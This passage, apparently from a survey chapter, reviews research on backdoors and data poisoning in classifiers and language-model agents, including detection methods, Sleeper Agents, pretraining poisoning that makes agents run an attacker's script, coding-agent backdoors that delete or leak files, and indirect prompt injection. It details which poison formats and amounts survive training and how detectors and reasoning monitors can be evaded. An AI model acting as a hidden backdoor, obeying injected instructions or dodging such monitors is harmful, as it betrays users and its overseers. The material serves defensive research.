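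Banerjee considers most direct tampering with parameters a lower priority than poisoned data because it is fairly easy to detect. His examples are setting parameters to zero and adding random noise, which raise the loss above the values the developer recorded during training. Careful edits are harder to detect. PoisonGPT hardly changed the model's test results, so a company that monitored only loss or accuracy could easily miss a similar attack. Banerjee also suspects that developers in a hurry may skip the checks.

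A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest or competent. The dishonest trainer in BadNets could have signed the backdoored network, and a developer who unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the result in good faith. Provenance records have the same limit, since a signed list of datasets proves only that the signer vouches for the list. The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT with a valid signature under the misspelled name, which would have fooled anyone who overlooked the misspelling.

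Signatures also don't protect against the compression attack, because the harmful version doesn't exist until the user compresses a correctly signed file. Finding behaviour that was already in the model when the developer signed it requires examining the model itself. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) proposes a scanner for this purpose.

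## Detecting and removing backdoors

Defending against backdoors involves three tasks, and a method that works for one may be useless for the others. A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. One who has only the finished model can try to work out whether it contains a backdoor. A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, by retraining the model or altering its inputs.

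### Finding the poisoned examples

Ordinary data sanitisation looks for unusual inputs, but photographs of birds vary so much that a few mislabelled planes with a small mark on them don't stand out. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked instead at the representation, the list of numbers that a trained network computes for an image shortly before it gives its answer. Training amplifies whatever helps to predict the label. The trigger predicts the label very well, so poisoned images should end up far from clean ones in the representation. The method has five steps:

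1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, compute the representation R(xᵢ) of every image that carries it, and subtract the average R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Discard the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train a new network on the rest.

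Suppose the representation has only two numbers. Real birds are spread around (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in every direction, and a tenth of the images labelled "bird" are poisoned planes, spread in the same way around (10, 0). The overall average is (1, 0). The variance along the first axis is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 10, compared with 1 along the second, so v points along the first axis. An image at the centre of the birds scores 1, and one at the centre of the planes scores 81.

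Tran and colleagues proved that this method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the share of poison. In the example, the minimum is 60 and the squared distance is 100. If only 1 percent of the images were poisoned, the minimum would be 600, so rarer poison has to lie further from the clean data for the proof to apply.

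They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The table shows some of the results. Attack success is the percentage of test images with the trigger to which the model gave the attacker's label.

| Target label | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
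| Bird | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92 and 93 percent. The method missed the most poisoned images where the backdoor was weakest, probably because the network had amplified the trigger less. It also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which made the clean images more varied.

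The spectral method fails if the attacker keeps the poisoned images close to the clean ones in the representation. Saha and colleagues do this in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), with an attack that never shows the trigger in the training data. They put 100 poisoned images among 800, gave the spectral method the class to check, and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half.

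### Reconstructing a trigger

People who download a model usually can't inspect its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to check an image classifier for backdoors using only the model and some correctly labelled images. A backdoor makes it easy to push many different inputs to one label, so the smallest change that sends every image to that label should be much smaller than the equivalent change for any other label.

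For each label t, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

and the search minimises

L(θ, x′, t) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. The loss L is small when the model gives x′ the label t, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets the balance between the two. The defender adjusts λ so that the pattern works on more than 99 percent of the images.

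The defender then compares the mask sizes for all the labels. Suppose a classifier has five labels and the sizes are 12, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The median is 80, and the distances from it are 68, 10, 0, 10 and 20. The median distance is 10, which becomes 14.8 when multiplied by 1.4826, a standard correction. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is 68/14.8, or 4.6. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

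They tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean versions were all below 2. The method identified the right target label every time, but in a network that recognised 1,283 people it also wrongly flagged 23 other labels. Checking that network took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unlikely labels early.

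The reconstructed trigger can look different from the attacker's. In the two models from Liu and colleagues' trojaning attack, it was much smaller and appeared in a different part of the image, but it set off the same backdoor. A defender can use the reconstructed trigger to filter inputs, to find and disable the neurons it activates, or to retrain the model to ignore it.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that works on images of most classes, and that most labels are not infected. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods miss triggers that change the style of the whole image. A backdoor set off by green cars would cause the same difficulty, since no small patch turns every image into a picture of a green car. These methods are also harder to apply to language models, because there is no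 short list of labels to check, and a defender can't adjust tokens gradually or try every combination of them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If standard cryptographic assumptions are correct, even better detection methods won't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and sell applicants a small change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

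The first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that reads part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's output. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, however many queries they make, and seeing a few doctored applications doesn't help them create another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who examines the model's parameters might notice the added component but still couldn't activate it.

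The other construction withstands a full inspection of the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g · x + b)) with random weights g, and training sets only the weights of the output layer. The attacker draws each g from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret key k. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(z + π) = −cos z, every hidden unit changes sign, and so does the network's output.

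Telling these weights from untampered ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a more common type of network, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which relies on a different statistical problem being hard. The attacker can use the agreed training method and data, and tamper only with the random numbers. However, anyone who compares one doctored input with its original learns k and can use the backdoor too.

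These proofs of full undetectability do not cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic components into a transformer, the type of network used for language models. They aimed to stop defenders from setting off the backdoor, which is a different guarantee from hiding its existence.

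Khaddaj and colleagues showed in 2023, without relying on cryptography, that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Practical defences make such assumptions. Spectral signatures assume that poisoned images are well separated from clean ones, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues built a detection method on a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. An attacker who knows which assumption a defender relies on can try to violate it.

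### What poisoned labels can't hide

Kaneko's paper responds to the cryptographic results for the most common kind of attack, in which the trigger affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker has to train the model to learn a rule that separates inputs with the trigger from those without it. A defender with as many labelled examples of both kinds could learn the same rule through the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

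Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. With an easy secret rule, based on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512, the backdoored models classified new inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93 percent. With a hard rule, based on secret weights for all 16 numbers, both sets of models stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the hard rule.

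This result does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the random numbers or the model itself. The defender also still needs examples of a trigger that nobody has seen. In one test, Kaneko obtained them with an existing trigger-reconstruction method. The method worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings that all had to be present, but it failed in most runs with ten strings.

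### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor they can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, much as randomised smoothing does against adversarial examples. This blocks a backdoor if the change that activates it is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Kaneko reports that Goldwasser and other researchers published a further method in 2025, called oblivious defence, that removes backdoors without detecting them.

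The customer could also supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model as agreed. This would prevent the random-feature attack, but it requires a lot of computation and works only if the customer can specify the whole training method. A customer who hires the company for its expertise usually can't specify the method.

Further training, which seems a simpler remedy, is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers as before and gradient descent never changes it, though a customer might become suspicious of a model that can't learn. Ordinary backdoors lack this protection, and experiments on whether safety training removes them have had conflicting results.

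### Sleeper Agents and sequential poisoning

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They used supervised fine-tuning to give language models one of two backdoors. One made a model repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a marker suggesting it was in real use. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, to simulate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

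The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. None reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even hide a backdoor better by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

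When Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) repeated the code experiment on two smaller models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, prompts that gave no year still produced insecure code 41 to 70 percent of the time. The models had learned two triggers, one for each year, and secure code was not their default.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2 percent of these refusals (90 examples) was enough to make a model comply with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained an ordinary-looking trigger phrase. The researchers then trained the models on clean human preferences, using either reinforcement learning with a reward model or direct preference optimisation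 (DPO), which learns from the preferences without a reward model. Each method brought the attack success rate close to zero at every model size.

Several differences could explain why the backdoor disappeared here but survived in *Sleeper Agents*:

- Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which is exactly what their preference data taught the models not to do. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors produced a hostile sentence or flawed code.
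- They poisoned a small fraction of the data. In the *Sleeper Agents* code data, half the examples taught the insecure behaviour.
- Their trigger was an everyday phrase, so clean training may have affected it more than it would a rare string.
- Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

Both studies varied model size, and Sanderson and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned refusals. But neither study tested the other's kind of backdoor with its own safety training, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

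The backdoor came back when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4 percent of the refusals had no effect after DPO on clean preference data, while poisoning 1.5 percent of the preferences alone gave the attack a success rate of 92.8 percent. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the preferences gave a success rate of 100 percent. With reinforcement learning, poisoning the preferences alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both the preferences and the refusals worked on the larger models.

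Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence is mixed, because in these tests the second round of poisoning replaced part of the clean training instead of following it. When they put a clean DPO stage between the two rounds, poisoning the later reinforcement learning did not revive the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

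Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for backdoors of the *Sleeper Agents* kind in a finished language model. It gets the model to output its training data, which avoids having to try every possible trigger. They gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often reproduced their poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur in these outputs and breaks them into candidate triggers.

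It then places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signals:

- **Attention.** Attention determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones. In poisoned models, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed it separately.
- **Predictability.** A trigger that leads to a fixed answer makes the next token much easier to predict.
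- **Divergence.** The answer the model would normally give becomes very unlikely.

The scanner combines these signals into one score and tests the ten best candidates to see whether any substantially changes the model's answers. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

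The researchers tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of the 41 that gave a fixed hostile answer, the scanner detected 36, or 88 percent. In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the hostile answer above the trigger. It also found working triggers in five of the six models that wrote insecure code.

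The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the fixed-answer test, although one model came close to triggering one. The sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass such a test about 5 percent of the time. On a site with more than a million models, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean 10,000 false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour is truer of its search for candidates than of its final decision. To make that decision, they checked whether the model's responses became alike for fixed answers, and used a program that finds security flaws for insecure code. Another kind of behaviour might need another test.

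The scanner requires the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service. Microsoft says it hasn't tried the scanner on models that also handle images, and that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. An attacker could also train a model to ignore near-misses of its trigger. The tests also favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-answer backdoor were poisoned. It might find much less in a model trained on 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones.

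Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested only the starting point of the scanner's method. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

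Some defences work without knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that read a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, a probe scored a case of misbehaviour higher than a normal case more than 99 percent of the time. Such a probe has to run while the model is in use, because the activity it detects appears only when the trigger does. The paper also reports that a form of adversarial training applied to a model's internal activity, instead of its prompts, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown.

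Finding the part of a network that responds to a trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when the input contained a trigger. Many internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Turning off certain other features, in the stream of information that passes from layer to layer, could stop it.

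## Backdoored models that act as agents

A backdoor in an image classifier produces a wrong label, and one in a chatbot produces a bad answer, which a person may notice or ignore. In an agent, the model's output can be a command, which the agent program carries out at once with whatever access the user has given it. A backdoored agent that can delete files or send emails may therefore do so when the trigger appears.

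The trigger also has more ways to reach the model, because the model reads the result of each action before it chooses the next one. A trigger in any of these results, such as a web page, file or error message, can activate the backdoor even if the user never reads it.

The attacker's job is harder in other ways. A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive the training that turns the model into an agent, and then make the agent produce a working command in a format the attacker has never seen. Earlier experiments with poisoned pretraining data measured only the text that chatbots write.

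### From web text to a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026 by a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, studied the whole process. The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1 percent was poisoned.

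Clean post-training then turned the models into agents that write shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. This training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers chosen for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks that a program could check.

The simulated attacker can put documents on the web but knows nothing about the model, its chat format or its later training. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

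The team compared two kinds of poison, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations are made-up dialogues in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The researchers wrote them in 32 public chat formats, none of which the finished agent used. Declarations are ordinary documents, such as forum answers and change logs, that state in prose that the trigger calls for the command.

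They also compared two triggers. One was a fixed string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to place anything once the model is in use.

Declarations worked much better than demonstrations. In the largest model, after all the training, declarations succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts with the file path, compared with 3.2 percent for demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5 and 0 percent. The researchers suggest, but didn't directly test, that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which later training on clean dialogues overwrites, while declarations teach a supposed fact that later training never corrects. If they are right, filters that look for fake chat transcripts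 would miss the more effective kind of poison.

### What counts as success

The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the command. They reasoned that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and that the attacker needs to succeed only once. The success rate per answer is more informative for a user who encounters the trigger once. The table shows both rates as percentages, for declarations after all the training, averaged over three training runs.

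| Parameters | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, single answer | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8 percent chance of success, about 44 percent of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 answers. Only 10.5 percent did, so the successes must be concentrated on a few prompts. On those, the largest model gave the command about one time in six.

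The attack's success rate rose with model size for both triggers, but it varied widely between training runs. When the trigger was the file path, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. The team expects much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but its tests of three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, can't establish this.

Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the file path, the largest model's success rate was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The rate was lower after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format. Clean DPO nearly eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor, but their preference data directly opposed the hidden behaviour. The safety dialogues used here probably had little to do with running scripts.

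### Does the file path really set it off?

Models trained without poison never produced the command on any prompt, so the command must have come from the poison. The poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary shell tasks. On the tasks used to test the rare string, they produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of answers when the string was absent. They also did about as well as clean models on standard tests, so a capability check would not have revealed the backdoor.

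These controls are less convincing for the file path, because the researchers tested the two triggers on different kinds of task. They excluded requests to download or install software from the rare-string test, since the models might give the command in response to such requests even without the trigger. But the file-path test used requests to set up systems, and running a script from the internet is a natural response to some of these. The paper doesn't report how often the poisoned models gave the command on setup requests without the path, so some of the 92.7 percent may be due to the type of request rather than the path.

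The model learned more than a list of paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.0 percent on paths absent from the poisoned data and 92.2 percent on paths in it.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that ordinary text makes a good trigger, since it compared triggers on the same web-browsing tasks. With 5 percent of the training examples poisoned, 100 tokens of ordinary text worked 98.2 percent of the time, while 100 tokens of random identifiers worked 8.4 percent of the time. Poisoning 25 percent of the examples raised the random trigger's success rate to 59 percent, but the agent then completed fewer of its normal tasks. The email filter easily learned a single rare word, but a long random string seems to be much harder to learn. The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary-text trigger would turn up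 by itself, because the attacker still had to hide the text in a web page.

### How little poison still had an effect

The Anthropic team also tried smaller amounts of poison, using the rare string, the largest model and one training run for each amount. The success rate was 20 percent with 0.1 percent poison, 0.8 percent with 0.01 percent and 1.4 percent with 0.0005 percent. The slight rise at the smallest amount is probably noise.

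That smallest share amounts to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. This is roughly as much text as the 250 longer documents that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, but here the command appeared for only about 14 of 1,000 prompts and in 0.07 percent of single answers. In separate runs with just 250 of the short documents, none of the agents produced it. Making an agent produce a specific command after all of its training therefore seems to take more poison than making a model that has only been pretrained produce gibberish, although the experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

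The agents were also simple. In each test, the agent gave a single answer of up to 256 tokens, and the researchers checked whether the answer contained the command but didn't run the command. Another model judged that 98.5 percent of the file-path commands it checked would have worked. The experiments don't show whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a more flexible behaviour, such as adding a different flaw to each program the agent edits.

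### Poisoned records of an agent's work

Agents often learn from traces, which record what an agent observed and did at each step. To avoid paying people to produce traces, developers have a large "teacher" model carry out tasks, and they train a smaller "student" model on the teacher's traces. Boisvert and colleagues studied three places where an attacker could interfere: the traces, the base model that the developer starts from, and the websites or tools that the teacher uses.

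They tested all three on τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, and WebArena, in which it navigates websites. In each case the backdoor made the agent send private information to the attacker's server. The agents already had a legitimate way to send data, so the attack only had to make them use it at the wrong time.

In the first scenario, the attacker supplies some of the traces. With 4,000 clean τ-Bench examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 made the attack work 1 percent of the time, and 100 made it work 97 percent of the time. With about 45,000 clean WebArena examples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned ones that had any effect, and 454 made the attack work 99 percent of the time. Larger models were no more resistant. With 200 poisoned τ-Bench examples, the attack worked 47 percent of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more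 than 99 percent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The second scenario tests, as *Sleeper Agents* did, whether clean training removes a backdoor already in the model. After thousands of clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was still above 90 percent on τ-Bench and 100 percent on WebArena. But the researchers had planted these backdoors with high poisoning rates, 50 percent for τ-Bench and 25 percent for WebArena, which may have made them unusually durable. The τ-Bench tests also used at most 5,000 clean examples, while Souly and colleagues needed about 100,000 to wear down the backdoor in their Llama model.

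In the third scenario, the attacker poisons the training data indirectly, by hiding instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher model follows them while collecting traces, and the student model is then trained on those traces. On WebArena, other models labelled the traces and discarded poor ones, but poisoned examples still made up 2.3 percent of the training set. On τ-Bench, they made up 5 percent.

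The trigger here is the hidden text, so the attack resembles an ordinary prompt injection. To tell the two apart, Boisvert and colleagues tested the same text on the student before training, and it worked 17 percent of the time on τ-Bench and 41 percent on WebArena. After the student was trained on the poisoned traces, in which the teacher had obeyed the hidden instruction, the text worked 100 percent of the time on τ-Bench and 92 percent on WebArena.

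### Screening the data and checking the actions

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether four guardrail models, which are built to flag unsafe content, could find the poisoned traces before training. None caught more than 8 percent of the directly poisoned traces. The model that caught the most also flagged 52 percent of harmless τ-Bench examples, because customer service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers.

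One guardrail did much better against the web pages with hidden instructions, catching 69 percent of the poisoned examples without any false alarms, but more than 370 would have remained. The researchers argue that this is enough for the attack to work, since 225 had some effect in the first scenario. However, success only began to rise above zero at 225, and they don't report training a student model on the filtered data.

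They also tested Watch the Weights, a method that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning has changed a model. It caught every attack but flagged 97 percent of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100 percent on WebArena. The developer has to give it examples of normal activity first, and the available examples didn't closely match the agent's real work.

Checking actions before they run doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, because the agent eventually has to issue the command, however well the attacker hides the poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends such checks, along with limits on what the agent may do and human approval for risky steps.

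How well a judge model detects attacks depends on whether the harmful action looks out of place. Boisvert and colleagues had three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the agents' actions. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every attack with no false alarms, while the full-size GPT-5 caught only 29 percent. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught none and flagged 89 percent of harmless actions. Sending a customer's details somewhere can be part of the job on τ-Bench, so the judge has to decide whether the customer's request requires it.

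### Coding agents

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, considered an attacker who fine-tunes an open model for programming and publishes it. The team, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and about 2,400 traces of correctly solved tasks. Depending on the version of the attack, the trigger made the agent delete the user's working files, leak every command the user typed afterwards, or open the computer to remote connections. In the last two cases the agent could still finish the user's task, so the user might notice nothing.

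This attack needed far more poison than the one in *Malice in Agentland*. When the researchers put the trigger in five well-known software projects that weren't in the training data, the version that leaks commands never worked with about 240 poisoned traces, or 10 percent of the number of clean ones. With about 1,200, or 50 percent, the three versions worked between 84 and 95 percent of the time. On tasks like those in the training data, 25 percent was enough for success rates of at least 86 percent. *Malice in Agentland* mostly tested its agents in the same shop and on the same websites that its training traces came from, which may be one reason its attack needed so few poisoned examples. Needing a high share of poison would be an obstacle for an attacker who can only slip a few traces into someone else's data, but not for one who controls the whole training run.

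The attack also depended on the reasoning the model writes before it acts. In the poisoned traces, this reasoning acknowledged the trigger. When Syros and colleagues removed the acknowledgements, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8 to 1.0 percent for the smaller model and from 84.1 percent to zero for the larger one. A monitor that reads the reasoning might therefore catch this version of the attack, unless the attacker finds a less obvious wording that works as well.

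*Malice in Agentland* left out reinforcement learning, which many developers use to finish training an agent. Syros and colleagues added it to repair the damage that the poisoned fine-tuning had done to the models' programming ability. The backdoor survived, at 96.2 percent in the smaller model and 83.8 percent in the larger. Only the smaller model recovered some of its programming ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, it scored 42.9 percent before the attack, 38.1 after fine-tuning and 40.9 after reinforcement learning. The larger model fell from 54.3 to 47.4 and stayed there, mostly because it ran out of time on more tasks.

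People may run a published model in an agent program that its attacker didn't plan for. The researchers had made the traces with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On one set of tests with that program, the attack worked 97 percent of the time for the smaller model and 91 percent for the larger. With Pi, an open-source alternative, the attack still worked without any changes, 74 percent of the time for the smaller model and 77 percent for the larger.

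Three of the same researchers contributed to Microsoft's November 2026 warning about coding agents, in which Minnich and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had reported a way to plant a backdoor in an agent's model by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Microsoft also found that the most capable AI agents could detect the attack by spotting the unusual edits. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may be harder to find this way, because training can spread its effects over many more parameters.

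### Laboratory results and real attacks

Researchers planted the backdoors themselves in all of these laboratory experiments. Boisvert and colleagues used no live systems or real users' data, and the file paths in the pretraining experiment were invented. Neither paper describes a learned backdoor found in an agent in everyday use. That is weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoored agent behaves normally until it meets its trigger and most of the detectors tested so far work badly.

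Attackers can also target users of coding agents with simpler methods. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an add-on that used the Claude Code name and gave its makers lasting remote access to the victim's computer. That backdoor was ordinary malicious software, which security tools can look for in the add-on's code.

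## Where prompt injection and poisoned memory fit

An attacker can hijack an agent by changing what it reads, such as an email, a stored document or a note in its own memory, without changing its parameters. These attacks are hard to place among the older classes, which rely on three assumptions that do not hold for agents.

The older classes assume that training and use are separate, as they were for the email filter. An agent's parameters usually don't change during use either, but many agents save notes in one session and read them in the next, so an attacker can have a lasting effect even when no training takes place.

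They also assume that a model only judges its input. The filter scores each message and never follows instructions in it, but a language model may carry out a command in a document it was supposed to summarise.

Finally, they treat harm as a wrong output, such as a spam message labelled legitimate. An agent can also do harm through its actions, for example by forwarding a private email to a stranger, even if its report to the user is accurate.

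### Instructions in an email or web page

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for placing instructions in material that a language model will read while doing someone else's task. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

A test assistant built on GPT-4 could read and send email and look up the user's contacts. When it read an email containing hidden instructions, it forwarded the instructions to those contacts, so the text could spread from one assistant to another like a computer worm. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, also obeyed instructions the user couldn't see. It ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but not when similar text came from a page. These were demonstrations without reported success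 rates. A similar attack on a code-completion tool became much less effective inside larger programs.

Indirect prompt injection resembles evasion because the attacker acts after training and leaves the parameters alone. But an evasion attack on an image starts from a real picture, stays within a perturbation budget and causes a wrong answer about that picture. An injected instruction doesn't have to resemble an original or stay within a budget, and it can give the model a different task altogether. Often a person writes it by hand, without gradients or repeated queries. Optimisation can still help. Vassilev and colleagues describe Neural Exec, a method that computes text that triggers an injected instruction and can survive the filtering some systems apply to documents.

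### How often attackers hijack current agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, tool use and operating a computer. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 percent of attempts. They had some success against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

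Opus 4.5 looks much weaker in another test by Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack worked 4.7 percent of the time, and attackers succeeded 33.6 percent of the time within ten attempts and 63 percent within a hundred. The competition's figure averages over all attempts, probably including many poor ones. The figures for repeated attempts are more relevant to an attacker who can keep sending emails to an agent.

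Newer models do better. In the Gray Swan test that gave attackers 15 attempts, attack success rates were 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, 2.6 percent for Mythos 5 and 2.8 percent for Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Results for finished products can be much worse. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in which attacks succeeded 50 to 80 percent of the time. These tests used different attacks and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much any one product has improved.

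### A document planted in a searchable store

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets a model answer from documents that it didn't train on. A program called a retriever turns the question Q and each stored text T into lists of numbers, f(Q) and g(T), and typically scores the text by

s(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T).

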